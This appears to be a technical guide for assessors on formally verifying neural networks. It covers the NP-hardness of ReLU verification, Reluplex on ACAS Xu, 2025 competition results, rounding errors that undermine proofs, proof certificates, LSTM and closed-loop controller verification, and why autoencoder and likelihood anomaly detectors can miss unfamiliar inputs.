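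The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU neuron can evaluate a clause:

$$c = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

The result is 1 if at least one of the statements is true and 0 otherwise. With n clauses, the results add up to n only if every clause is satisfied. A tool that could always quickly decide whether the output can reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

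One step of the published proof is wrong. Network inputs can be fractions, so the construction has to force each input x close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues tried to do this by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, where ε is a very small number. But the expression equals 0 at x = 0.5, so 0.5 meets the requirement. Requiring ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) to equal ½ would work, because for inputs between 0 and 1 this holds only at x = 0 and x = 1.

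*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof, and the theorem still holds. It also showed that the problem remains hard in the worst case even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value.

The theorem implies that every complete verifier will probably be very slow on some networks. It cannot be used to predict how long a particular network will take to verify, and it gives no reason to prefer one ReLU architecture to another, since even the simplest are hard to verify in the worst case.

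The theorem also applies to the search for a counterexample. Once found, a counterexample can be checked with one run of the network, whereas a proof has to cover every input and may need a huge number of cases. The competition benchmark SAT ReLU illustrates the difference. Its 100 networks encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, using a construction inspired by the hardness proof, and half of them have a counterexample. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but completed only 9 of the 50 proofs. Three other tools solved all 100 problems, so networks built this way are not necessarily hard to verify at this size.

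### ACAS Xu: from days to seconds

Reluplex, the algorithm that Katz and colleagues tested on ACAS Xu, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It represents each neuron by two variables, one for the ReLU's input and one for its output. During the search, these variables may temporarily take values that are inconsistent with the ReLU function. Reluplex repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times.

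This avoided most of the possible cases. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled all the others, and the nested splits stayed far below 300 deep for every property. They also compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple properties, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all of them, the slowest in 93 seconds, while Gurobi, the best of the other solvers, solved three. Gurobi finished quickly when it needed no case splits and timed out when it did.

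The ten main properties were harder to check. One of them requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in about four and a half days of computing time, or 2.7 hours per network on average. Another property took 50 hours on a single network.

The 2025 competition used the same ten properties but checked the first four on all 45 networks, which made 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum) solved them all, including the property on which Reluplex had run out of time. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. A typical proof took α,β-CROWN about eight seconds, including six to start up. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, but nnenum often finished in less than two seconds without a GPU (a graphics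 processor, which performs many calculations in parallel).

Engineers outside research groups can now run this kind of analysis. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* explains how to use the tool on these networks from MATLAB R2026a or later.

### What the competition results show

In the competition, each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which may total at most six hours. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of similar cost, and each team chooses its machine type and settings in advance. Tools earn no extra points for finishing a proof early.

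The tool that does best on a benchmark gets 100 points, whatever the benchmark's size, so a set of 12 control problems counts as much as a set of 1,080 text-classification problems. The table gives the main-track results for 2025 under exact scoring. The last column shows how many answers counted as wrong under the tolerance of one millionth.

| Tool | Score (maximum 1,600) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or invalid, exact | Wrong or invalid, with tolerance |
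|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems, or 95%. This overstates how well it would do on larger networks, because the 1,080 text problems use networks with only 128 hidden neurons. Without them, the figure is 92%. All 124 unsolved problems involved image classifiers: 71 from CIFAR-100, 25 from TinyImageNet, 27 from a set of fully connected networks and one from MetaRoom.

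Whether a network is convolutional does not by itself determine how hard it is to verify. The problems for the 27 fully connected networks came from models with seven layers of 250 neurons and at most 1.1 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 150 problems for malware classifiers that include convolutional layers and have up to 1.5 million parameters. The properties and time limits differed, so the comparison supports no stronger conclusion about layer type.

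Small networks can also be hard to verify when the property covers a large set of inputs. The 12 control problems use networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, but the property must hold throughout a bounded state space, not just near recorded examples. α,β-CROWN solved all 12, PyRAT eight and NNV three. Because these networks include the motion of the controlled system, verifying them is a form of closed-loop analysis.

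Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on GPUs. This combination suits GPUs because bounding a case consists largely of matrix multiplications, and a GPU can process many cases at once. The two highest-scoring tools used GPUs, but PyRAT came third on a machine with 64 processors and no GPU. PyRAT represents the possible values of a layer as zonotopes, which are many-sided shapes that preserve some of the relations between neurons.

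α,β-CROWN won every edition from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou and colleagues, who belong to its team. However, the teams tune their tools for the competition, and an assessor who runs one with default settings on an unfamiliar network may solve fewer problems. NeuralSAT's developers state that their tool needs no such tuning.

### How a proof can be wrong

A verifier is a program and can contain bugs. Even when several tools agree that a property holds, they may all have missed a counterexample. Some benchmarks make such errors harder to detect because they exclude every image that an attack can break, which leaves few false properties that could expose a faulty tool.

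Benchmarks with known answers can expose such errors. SoundnessBench contains 50 problems, each with a deliberately hidden counterexample that the usual search methods tend to miss, so any reported proof is wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 but reported 12 false proofs, and CORA found none and reported 18 false proofs. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, so the tool's perfect result is weaker evidence than an independent test would be, but the other tools' false proofs are errors regardless of who designed it.

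The exact scoring awarded points for these 30 false proofs instead of penalising them, probably because the counterexamples broke the properties by so little that the violations disappeared when the organisers recalculated the outputs. With the tolerance, all 30 counted as wrong. Similarly, on CIFAR-100, the exact scoring accepted 190 proofs from NNV and 29 counterexamples from α,β-CROWN. Since there were only 200 problems, at least 19 properties counted as both proved and violated.

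The organisers' tolerance can also make a correct proof count as wrong, because an input that comes within one millionth of violating the property counts as a counterexample even if the property holds exactly. PyRAT had 97 MetaRoom proofs accepted under exact scoring, but two of them counted as wrong with the tolerance. The scores alone do not show whether PyRAT made a mistake in those two cases.

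These disagreements come from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0 because rounding the first sum removes the 1. A neuron in an image classifier may add thousands of products, and different processors may add them in different orders. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) identifies precision and the order of operations as the two main sources of such differences in verification.

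Floating-point rounding can invalidate a proof even if the verifier has no other bug. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs to an existing network that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness results. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier return wrong results. This second finding matters to an assessor when the network's supplier has an interest in passing.

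Tool developers can reduce the risk from rounding errors in several ways. Reluplex measures its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recalculates its equations from the original ones if the error exceeds one millionth. Exact arithmetic would avoid the error but is usually at least ten times slower. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds allow for rounding.

Besides its exact methods, NNV includes one based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that handles larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The competition's tables count results from either kind of method as "verified", so an assessor needs to know which method produced a result, as well as which tool.

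### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it. A proof certificate would make a verifier's claim that a property holds checkable too. The verifier records each step of its proof, and a separate, much simpler program checks the steps.

For the two-neuron network, a certificate for y ≤ 2 would list the three cases from the branch-and-bound proof and the inequality that settles each one. In the case where the first neuron is inactive, it would record

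$$y \le \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + 1$$

and the input limits x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1, each multiplied by ½. Adding these gives y ≤ 2. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole input set, that each relaxation is valid and that the sums are correct. It can do this in exact fractions, and it does not need to know how the verifier chose its splits.

Certificates for real networks are much longer. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits to prove the "clear of conflict" property for 41 ACAS Xu networks, or about 37,000 per network. Only a program can check that many cases. Katz and colleagues proposed externally checkable proofs in 2017, but Kaulen and colleagues still describe requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal.

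A certificate protects the assessor against errors in the verifier. However, if the checker treats the network as a formula over exact numbers, the certificate does not cover the rounding that occurs when the product runs the network. It also cannot show that the developer chose the right property to verify.

### What to ask the developer for

The assessor should ask for the network and property files, the verifier's settings, and its complete output, including every timeout. A statement such as "95% verified" is not enough, because the remaining 5% may lie in the part of the operating domain where an error would be most dangerous. For each unsolved problem, the developer should say whether it was split further, tested or left open.

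The developer should also state whether the method is sound, whether the soundness claim accounts for rounding errors, and what numerical precision the verifier and the product use. If the product stores its weights at lower precision than the verified version, the proof does not cover the product's network.

A safety margin helps a proved property hold despite small rounding differences. In the two-neuron example, the property y ≤ 2 has no margin, because the output reaches 2 whenever x₁ = 1. A requirement of y ≤ 2.1 leaves a margin of 0.1, while rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes numbers of this size by roughly a ten-millionth per operation. In a large network, rounding errors can add up or grow from layer to layer, so the developer should estimate their total effect on the actual processor and prove the property with a margin larger than that effect.

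For the most important properties, a second verifier is a useful check if it works differently from the first, since two tools that use the same bound-propagation library may share its bugs. The assessor can also plant an error, for example by changing the required output so that a recorded input violates the property. If the verifier still reports a proof, it has failed the test, and the developer should find out why before relying on its other results.

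## LSTMs and other recurrent networks

A feedforward network's output depends only on its current input. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In its plainest form, with ReLUs, it computes

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step t and $h_{t-1}$ is the previous state. The weights W, U and b are the same at every step. The output may therefore depend on everything the network has read since it was last reset.

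*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, as the most widely used recurrent design, and verifies LSTMs that recognise spoken commands. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) names trajectory prediction in autonomous systems as another use, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) concerns safety-critical control. LSTMs also suit patient monitoring and estimates of a component's remaining life, where the trend can matter as much as the latest reading.

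### How an LSTM updates its memory

An LSTM carries two sets of numbers from step to step, the cell state c and the hidden state h. At each step it computes

$$\begin{aligned} f_t &= \sigma(W_f[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_f) \\ i_t &= \sigma(W_i[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_i) \\ o_t &= \sigma(W_o[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_o) \\ \tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_c[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_c) \\ c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t \\ h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) \end{aligned}$$

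Here σ is the sigmoid, the square brackets join two lists of numbers into one, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

The first three lines are the gates, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state to keep. The input gate i sets how much of the new content, the candidate c̃, to add to the cell state. The output gate o sets how much of the cell state appears in h, which is an input to both the next layer and the next time step.

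Suppose a single-unit LSTM has a cell state of 1, a forget gate f = 0.9, an input gate i = 0.5, a candidate value c̃ = 0.2 and an output gate o = 0.5. The new cell state is 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1, and the new hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(1), or about 0.38. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, about 35% of the original content remains after ten steps and almost none after a hundred, whereas all of it remains if the gate stays at 1.

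### Why products are hard to bound

Each activation in a ReLU network is a function of one number. An LSTM also multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Take the product f × c, and suppose that f lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and c between −1 and 1. Since fc − 0.7c = (f − 0.7)c, the product is never more than 0.2 away from 0.7c:

$$0.7c - 0.2 \;\le\; fc \;\le\; 0.7c + 0.2$$

If the verifier splits the gate's range at 0.7, the error in each half falls to 0.1. More splits reduce it further, but unlike the error for a ReLU, it disappears only when the gate has a single possible value.

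The other two products have the form σ(x)·tanh(y). Ryou and colleagues point out that this surface is neither convex nor concave, and that no formula gives the flat planes that enclose it most tightly. Their verifier, Prover, calculates the surface at sampled points and uses linear programming to find the closest plane below those points. The plane could still rise above the surface elsewhere, so Prover then lowers it by the largest such excess. *STR-Cert* (2024), which reuses Prover's planes to verify text-recognition systems, also notes that the bound could be unsound without this last step.

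Even the best individual planes may be too loose to prove a property that holds. In one of Ryou and colleagues' examples, an LSTM takes a single step from an empty memory, with one input between −1.2 and 1.2, and the property requires the second output to exceed the first. Direct calculation shows that the difference never falls below about 0.10, but the best individual planes give a lower bound of only −0.11. Prover therefore computes several planes for each product and adjusts how it combines them until the lower bound on the difference rises above zero.

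No one knows whether a complete verification method can exist for networks with sigmoid, tanh and similar activations. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) presents a proof that deciding general properties of these networks is equivalent to deciding statements about addition, multiplication and exponentials of real numbers. Whether any algorithm can do that is a long-standing problem in logic, known as Tarski's exponential function problem.

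### Unrolling and the growth of bounds

A tool can verify a recurrent network over a fixed number of steps by unrolling it, which means making one copy of the network for each step and passing each copy's state to the next. The copies share the same weights and together form a feedforward network, so the methods for feedforward networks apply.

The number of parameters does not measure the size of the unrolled network, which grows with each time step. An LSTM with five inputs and 32 units has 4,864 parameters for any sequence length. Each step contains 160 sigmoid and tanh activations and 96 products, so 100 steps contain 16,000 activations and 9,600 products for the verifier to relax.

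The bounds can also grow with every step. Suppose that the cell state starts at zero and that each step adds between −0.1 and 0.1 to it. If the verifier can establish only that the forget gate is at most 1, its bound after 100 steps is ±10. If it can prove that the gate never exceeds 0.9, the bound never exceeds ±1, because

$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.9} = 1$$

A verifier may compute a bound of ±10 for a cell state that cannot reach 10. For example, the forget gate may be near 1 only for high readings, while the additions are near 0.1 only for low ones. No sequence would then keep all the old content and add the maximum at every step. Bounding the gate and the additions separately leaves out this relationship at each of the 100 steps, which makes the bound too wide.

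Errors in early steps usually have the largest effect because they pass through all the later ones. Lin and Hong therefore split the ranges of a few influential neurons, working from the earliest step to the latest, and recalculate the bounds for all later steps after each split. For the sigmoids and tanhs in an LSTM, they split at the point that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower bounds.

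### What verifiers have proved

POPQORN (2019) was the first method to propagate linear bounds through recurrent networks, according to *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Cert-RNN (2021) tightened the bounds on sigmoids, tanhs and products, and Prover introduced its fitted planes at about the same time. The 2025 paper's own verifier, DeepPrism, chooses the upper and lower planes together to keep the space between them small. Most tests of these methods use short sequences.

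The table compares DeepPrism with Prover and with RNN-Guard, a method from 2023, on LSTMs that read an image of a handwritten digit in four or seven pieces. It gives the percentage of images for which each tool proved that the classification stays the same when the inputs change by up to 0.012.

| Steps | Units per layer | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
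| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53 | 81 | 88 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

Every tool's success rate fell by at least 30 percentage points when the number of steps rose from four to seven. Networks with more units were easier to verify, although wider networks can represent more functions. This is the opposite of what we would expect if more flexible networks were harder to verify, as is commonly claimed. The networks were trained separately, so part of each difference may come from training.

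DeepPrism can also divide the region under each product into pieces and combine the planes from those pieces. For the two-layer network, with inputs changing by up to 0.020, it verified 18% of the images with two pieces and 64% with sixteen. Using sixteen pieces took less than three times as long as using two.

The results for speech are weaker than they look because the disturbances were tiny. On a set of recordings with 35 different commands, DeepPrism proved robustness for 46% of them and Prover for 44% when the disturbances were 100 decibels quieter than the recording. A disturbance that quiet has one hundred-thousandth of the recording's peak amplitude, less than the smallest difference that 16-bit audio can store. At 80 decibels below the recording, both tools proved robustness for only 3%.

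Lin and Hong started from POPQORN's bounds and tested LSTMs with 4 to 32 units over one to seven steps. They increased the permitted change until POPQORN's bounds failed, then checked whether splitting could complete the proof at that point. With 32 units and one step, the original bounds held for 34 of 50 images up to the largest change tested. With four or seven steps, they failed for all 50. Splitting completed 18 of those proofs at four steps and 8 at seven. This is a mild test, since the permitted change rose in increments of only 0.001 and splitting had to succeed just once.

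Plain recurrent networks can be verified over longer sequences. Lin and Hong unrolled networks with up to 128 units for up to 45 steps. At that size, however, splitting allowed only six more of 50 proofs to succeed with ReLUs and one more with tanh.

NNV, a tool in the verification competition, represents the possible values of a layer as star sets, which are combinations of a few directions subject to linear constraints. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV can compute exact or approximate star sets for recurrent networks. Exact analysis of a plain ReLU network needs case splits, so the number of sets can multiply at every step. The competition has no LSTM benchmark, so its results do not show how well any tool does on LSTMs.

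These lengths are far from many intended uses. A patient monitor that takes one reading per second performs 86,400 steps a day.

### Runs with no fixed length

An inductive invariant is a statement about the network's state that is true at the start and that every step preserves, so it covers runs of any length without unrolling. In the example with a forget gate of at most 0.9, "the cell state lies between −1 and 1" is an invariant. It is true at the start, when the cell state is zero, and if it is true before a step, the absolute value of the new cell state is at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. If the verifier can also prove that the output is acceptable for every cell state in this range, the property holds for runs of any length.

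Both checks concern one step, so the computation they need does not depend on the length of the run. The hard part is finding a suitable invariant. The range from −0.5 to 0.5 fails, because a cell state of 0.5 can become 0.55. The range from −5 to 5 passes, but it may be too wide to prove anything useful about the output. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz automated the search in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*. Ryou and colleagues report that this method uses binary search and works only for plain recurrent networks.

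For any LSTM with bounded inputs, an assessor can calculate at least one invariant by hand, a bound on the cell state. The hidden state always lies between −1 and 1, which limits the sum that enters the forget gate. If that sum never exceeds 2.19, the gate stays below 0.9. If the sum can reach 5, the gate can reach 0.993, and the cell state is guaranteed only to stay within about ±149. Because tanh is practically flat beyond ±5, a bound this wide places almost no limit on the output beyond the range of −1 to 1 that already holds.

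No verification method can, for every recurrent network, either prove that a property holds over runs of unlimited length or find a counterexample. In the 1990s, Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a recurrent network with a fixed number of neurons and rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a network ever produces a given output could therefore also decide whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible. Bollig gives a related proof that no algorithm can always decide, for plain recurrent ReLU networks with a sigmoid output, whether some input sequence of any length makes the output reach ½.

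Both proofs assume exact arithmetic. To simulate a Turing machine, the network stores an unlimited amount of data in the digits of a single number. For example, it can append a bit b to the stored number s by computing s/2 + b/2. After 100 bits, s needs 100 binary digits, but a 32-bit floating-point number has only 24. A deployed LSTM with 32 units stores 64 such numbers, so it has at most 2<sup>2048</sup> states, or about 10<sup>616</sup>. The question is decidable for this network in principle, though no computer could examine every state.

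The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs for particular networks, as the invariant above shows. An assessor can therefore expect a developer who claims to have verified unlimited operation to produce an invariant or a comparable argument. More complex requirements over time, such as "every alarm condition is eventually followed by an alarm", need a language that can express them, such as linear temporal logic. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) concerns neural agents with memory and requirements written in this logic.

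### Feedforward controllers in a feedback loop

A feedforward controller has no memory. However, the position and speed of the vehicle at one step influence the controller's next input, so the controller and the vehicle together behave like a recurrent network.

Suppose a controller steers a vehicle towards the centre of its lane. If x is the vehicle's offset from the centre, the controller outputs u = −0.5x and the next offset is x + u, so the offset halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and a tool that bounds x and u separately gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next offset. After ten steps its bound is about ±58, while the real offset is within ±0.001.

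Tools for closed-loop verification are designed to preserve the relation between x and u. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines α,β-CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models, which approximate the vehicle's motion by a polynomial plus an error range. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how CROWN-Reach and three other tools did on 12 benchmarks in a yearly "friendly competition" that does not rank its entrants. The benchmarks' controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The table shows four of the benchmarks.

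| Benchmark | Control steps | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | All four tools proved it, each in under four seconds. |
| Quadrotor altitude | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes. JuliaReach proved it only for a much smaller set of starting states. |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | No tool proved it. JuliaReach succeeded when the range of starting speeds was half as wide. |
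| Pole balanced on a cart | 500 | No tool proved it in full. CORA succeeded when each starting range was 40% of its original width. |

CORA's developers saw the effect of accumulated looseness in the docking benchmark, where their simulations looked stable but the computed set of possible states "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking benchmark's difficulty to its nonlinear safety requirement, and suspect that the high frequency of control steps makes the pole benchmark difficult. The number of steps alone does not predict the result, since cruise control takes more steps than docking.

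CORA's results table lists the pole benchmark as verified, with an asterisk because four starting ranges were reduced to 40% of their original size. The proof covers only 0.4<sup>4</sup>, or about 2.6%, of the original starting states, and an assessor who missed the asterisk would greatly overestimate its coverage.

Two controllers in a navigation benchmark have the same architecture, but their different weights make one much harder to verify. The harder one had ordinary training, while the other learned from whole sets of states at once. CORA needed 412 seconds for the harder one and 2.3 seconds for the other, which was the only one JuliaReach could verify.

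The result also depends on how the analysis models the control loop. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models continuous updates, under which the same controller fails. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the requirement covers every acceleration the pilot may choose in response to an advisory. The tools simplified this by assuming either the middle acceleration or the worst one at each step. For one initial climb rate (−22.5 feet per second), CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety with the middle acceleration but found a violation with the worst one.

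### What to check in practice

The assessor should first establish what state the network starts from and when the software resets it. A proof that assumes the network starts from a zero state does not cover a patient monitor that still holds the previous patient's state, or a network that resumes after a sensor failure. Hamelbeck and Schiffer conclude from tests on a simulated system of tanks that engineers often underestimate the effect of errors in the initial state. They consider this effect especially important where the software restarts the network often, as in model predictive control, which chooses each command by predicting the system's future.

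The forget gate determines how long such an error lasts. If the gate never exceeds 0.9, an initial error of 5 in the cell state directly contributes less than 0.01 to that state after 59 steps. The error can last longer through the hidden state, which influences later gates. If the gate can stay at 1, the error may never fade. If the software does not reset the state, the property should cover every state in which a run can begin.

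The assessor should compare the longest run in service with the number of steps the proof covers. If the proof covers 50 steps, the software has to reset the network after 50 steps, or the developer has to provide an invariant. With frequent resets, the network loses information about slow trends that began before the last reset. A network verified for readings one second apart may also behave differently if the sensor starts to deliver them every two seconds.

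Tests should present the same current reading after different histories. A heart rate of 120 may warrant an alarm if it was 60 a minute ago, but not if the patient has been exercising for half an hour. Useful histories include long constant periods, slow drifts, missing readings and a sudden change after hours of stable readings.

Random input sequences are a poor way to test how an LSTM behaves at extreme cell states. Suppose the cell state starts at 0, the forget gate stays at 1, and each step adds either 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. After 100 steps, the cell state is typically about 1 away from zero. It reaches 10 or −10 only if all 100 additions have the same sign, which happens about once in 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> sequences. A sensor that drifts steadily in one direction could produce such a sequence on its first day of use.

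## Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Copying the input straight to the output would be trivial, so the design forces the data through a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck. The encoder g turns an input x of n numbers into a code of d numbers, where d is smaller than n, and the decoder h turns the code back into n numbers. Training minimises the reconstruction error, usually the mean squared difference between input and output:

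$$E(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \hat x_j)^2, \qquad \hat x = h(g(x))$$

Suppose a machine's temperature and vibration rise with its load and, on a suitable scale, are always equal and lie between 0 and 10. An autoencoder with a one-number code can encode the readings as their average and output that average twice. It reproduces (4, 4) exactly. If the vibration is too high for the temperature, as in (2, 6), the output is again (4, 4), and the error is 4.

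Engineers use this effect to detect unfamiliar inputs. They train the autoencoder on normal data only, choose an error threshold, and treat any input above it as an anomaly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) lists predictive maintenance, medical imaging and industrial inspection among the applications. In such a system the autoencoder is the safeguard, so an anomaly it misses goes on to the next component without warning.

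### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each input as a probability distribution. For every number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The network then draws a latent variable z = μ + σξ, where ξ is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and the decoder reconstructs the input from z. The same input therefore gives a slightly different output on each run.

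Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct x from the sampled codes. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as the code's distribution q(z|x) moves away from a fixed distribution p(z), usually the standard normal. For one latent variable, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is 0 for μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 0.82 for μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. The penalty keeps the codes in a common region, so that decoding a random draw from p(z) gives realistic data. The whole expression is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-likelihood of the input under the model, and developers can use it as a second possible alarm signal.

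A VAE can also help verify another network. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) joins a VAE's decoder to a vehicle controller, so the verifier works with a few latent variables instead of thousands of pixels. As with the image generator in the taxiway benchmark, the proof covers only images the decoder can produce.

### Why unfamiliar inputs can pass

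Training lowers the error on normal data but does nothing to raise it on other data. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) points out that the region of low error can therefore overlap substantially with the anomalies. In the machine example, the readings (50, 50) are five times higher than any normal value, yet the autoencoder reproduces them perfectly.

Bouman and Heskes prove that every fully trained linear autoencoder reproduces some inputs arbitrarily far from all normal data with zero error. This is because the network exactly reproduces every point on a flat surface fitted to the data, such as a line, and that surface extends without limit. ReLU networks can behave similarly because, far enough out, no more neurons switch on or off and the network becomes linear. Sigmoids limit the problem because they flatten out, but Bouman and Heskes found low errors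 in the gap between two clusters of normal data.

They also trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded points across the code space, ran each resulting image through the autoencoder and looked for low reconstruction errors. One image that resembled none of the three digits had an error of 0.014, while the best-reconstructed training image had 8.47. With the digits 0 and 1, a blend of the two had an error of 0.022, against at least 1.61 for the training images. These errors are probably sums over all 784 pixels, since a mean over pixels between 0 and 1 could not exceed 1. No error threshold could reject either image without also rejecting all the training data.

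These images came from a deliberate search, and a real camera might never produce them. The failures also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. They sometimes disappeared after one round of training and came back after the next, which makes them hard to rule out by testing a single version. For physical sensors, extrapolation is the more worrying failure, since a fault in a cooling system could well push temperature and vibration up together.

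### Likelihood as the alarm signal

A VAE's likelihood is another possible signal, since training fits it to the normal data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained generative models on one set of images and computed the likelihood of another. The table gives their results for Glow, whose likelihood can be computed exactly. The results are in bits per dimension, and a lower number means a higher likelihood.

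| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases the unfamiliar images had the higher likelihood. A monitor that raises an alarm at low likelihood would accept house numbers more readily than the animals and vehicles in its own training set. For VAEs, Nalisnick and colleagues show only histograms, which have the same shift. The effect does not work in both directions, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

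*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the effect is strongest for images that are simpler than the training data. A normal distribution shows how this can happen. If 3,072 values each follow a standard normal distribution, the point where all are zero has the highest density, about e<sup>1536</sup> times that of a typical draw. Yet practically no draw lands near it, because the squares of the values add up to about 3,072. Similarly, a plain grey image could have a very high likelihood in a model of photographs without resembling any of them.

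### Repairs

Some detectors also check whether the code itself is unusual. In the machine example, the two checks together catch both anomalies. The readings (50, 50) have the code 50, far outside the normal range of 0 to 10, while (2, 6) has the normal code 4 but a high reconstruction error. The two checks can still miss an anomaly whose code lies where two normal groups meet, such as the blend of 0 and 1. Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that distances and densities in the code space do not always work for detecting anomalies.

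Another fix adds a memory of normal patterns to the autoencoder. According to Bouman and Heskes, this limits how well it reconstructs anomalies but severely worsens its reconstruction of normal data. Developers can also train with artificial anomalies, but according to *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025), these must match the real ones, which nobody knows in advance. Normalised autoencoders, including the Wasserstein version, address the cause more directly because they are trained to give a high reconstruction error wherever normal data are rare.

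None of these repairs has established when autoencoder detection is reliable. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still describes the conditions for reliability as insufficiently understood.

### Working through the alarm threshold

A detector can separate normal from anomalous inputs well and still be useless in operation. Suppose a camera delivers 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the detector raises a false alarm on 1% of normal frames, or about 360 times an hour. If one frame in 10,000 is anomalous and the detector catches 90% of those, it raises 3.24 correct alarms an hour, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. The table gives the results for other false-alarm rates.

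| False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 360 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 8% |
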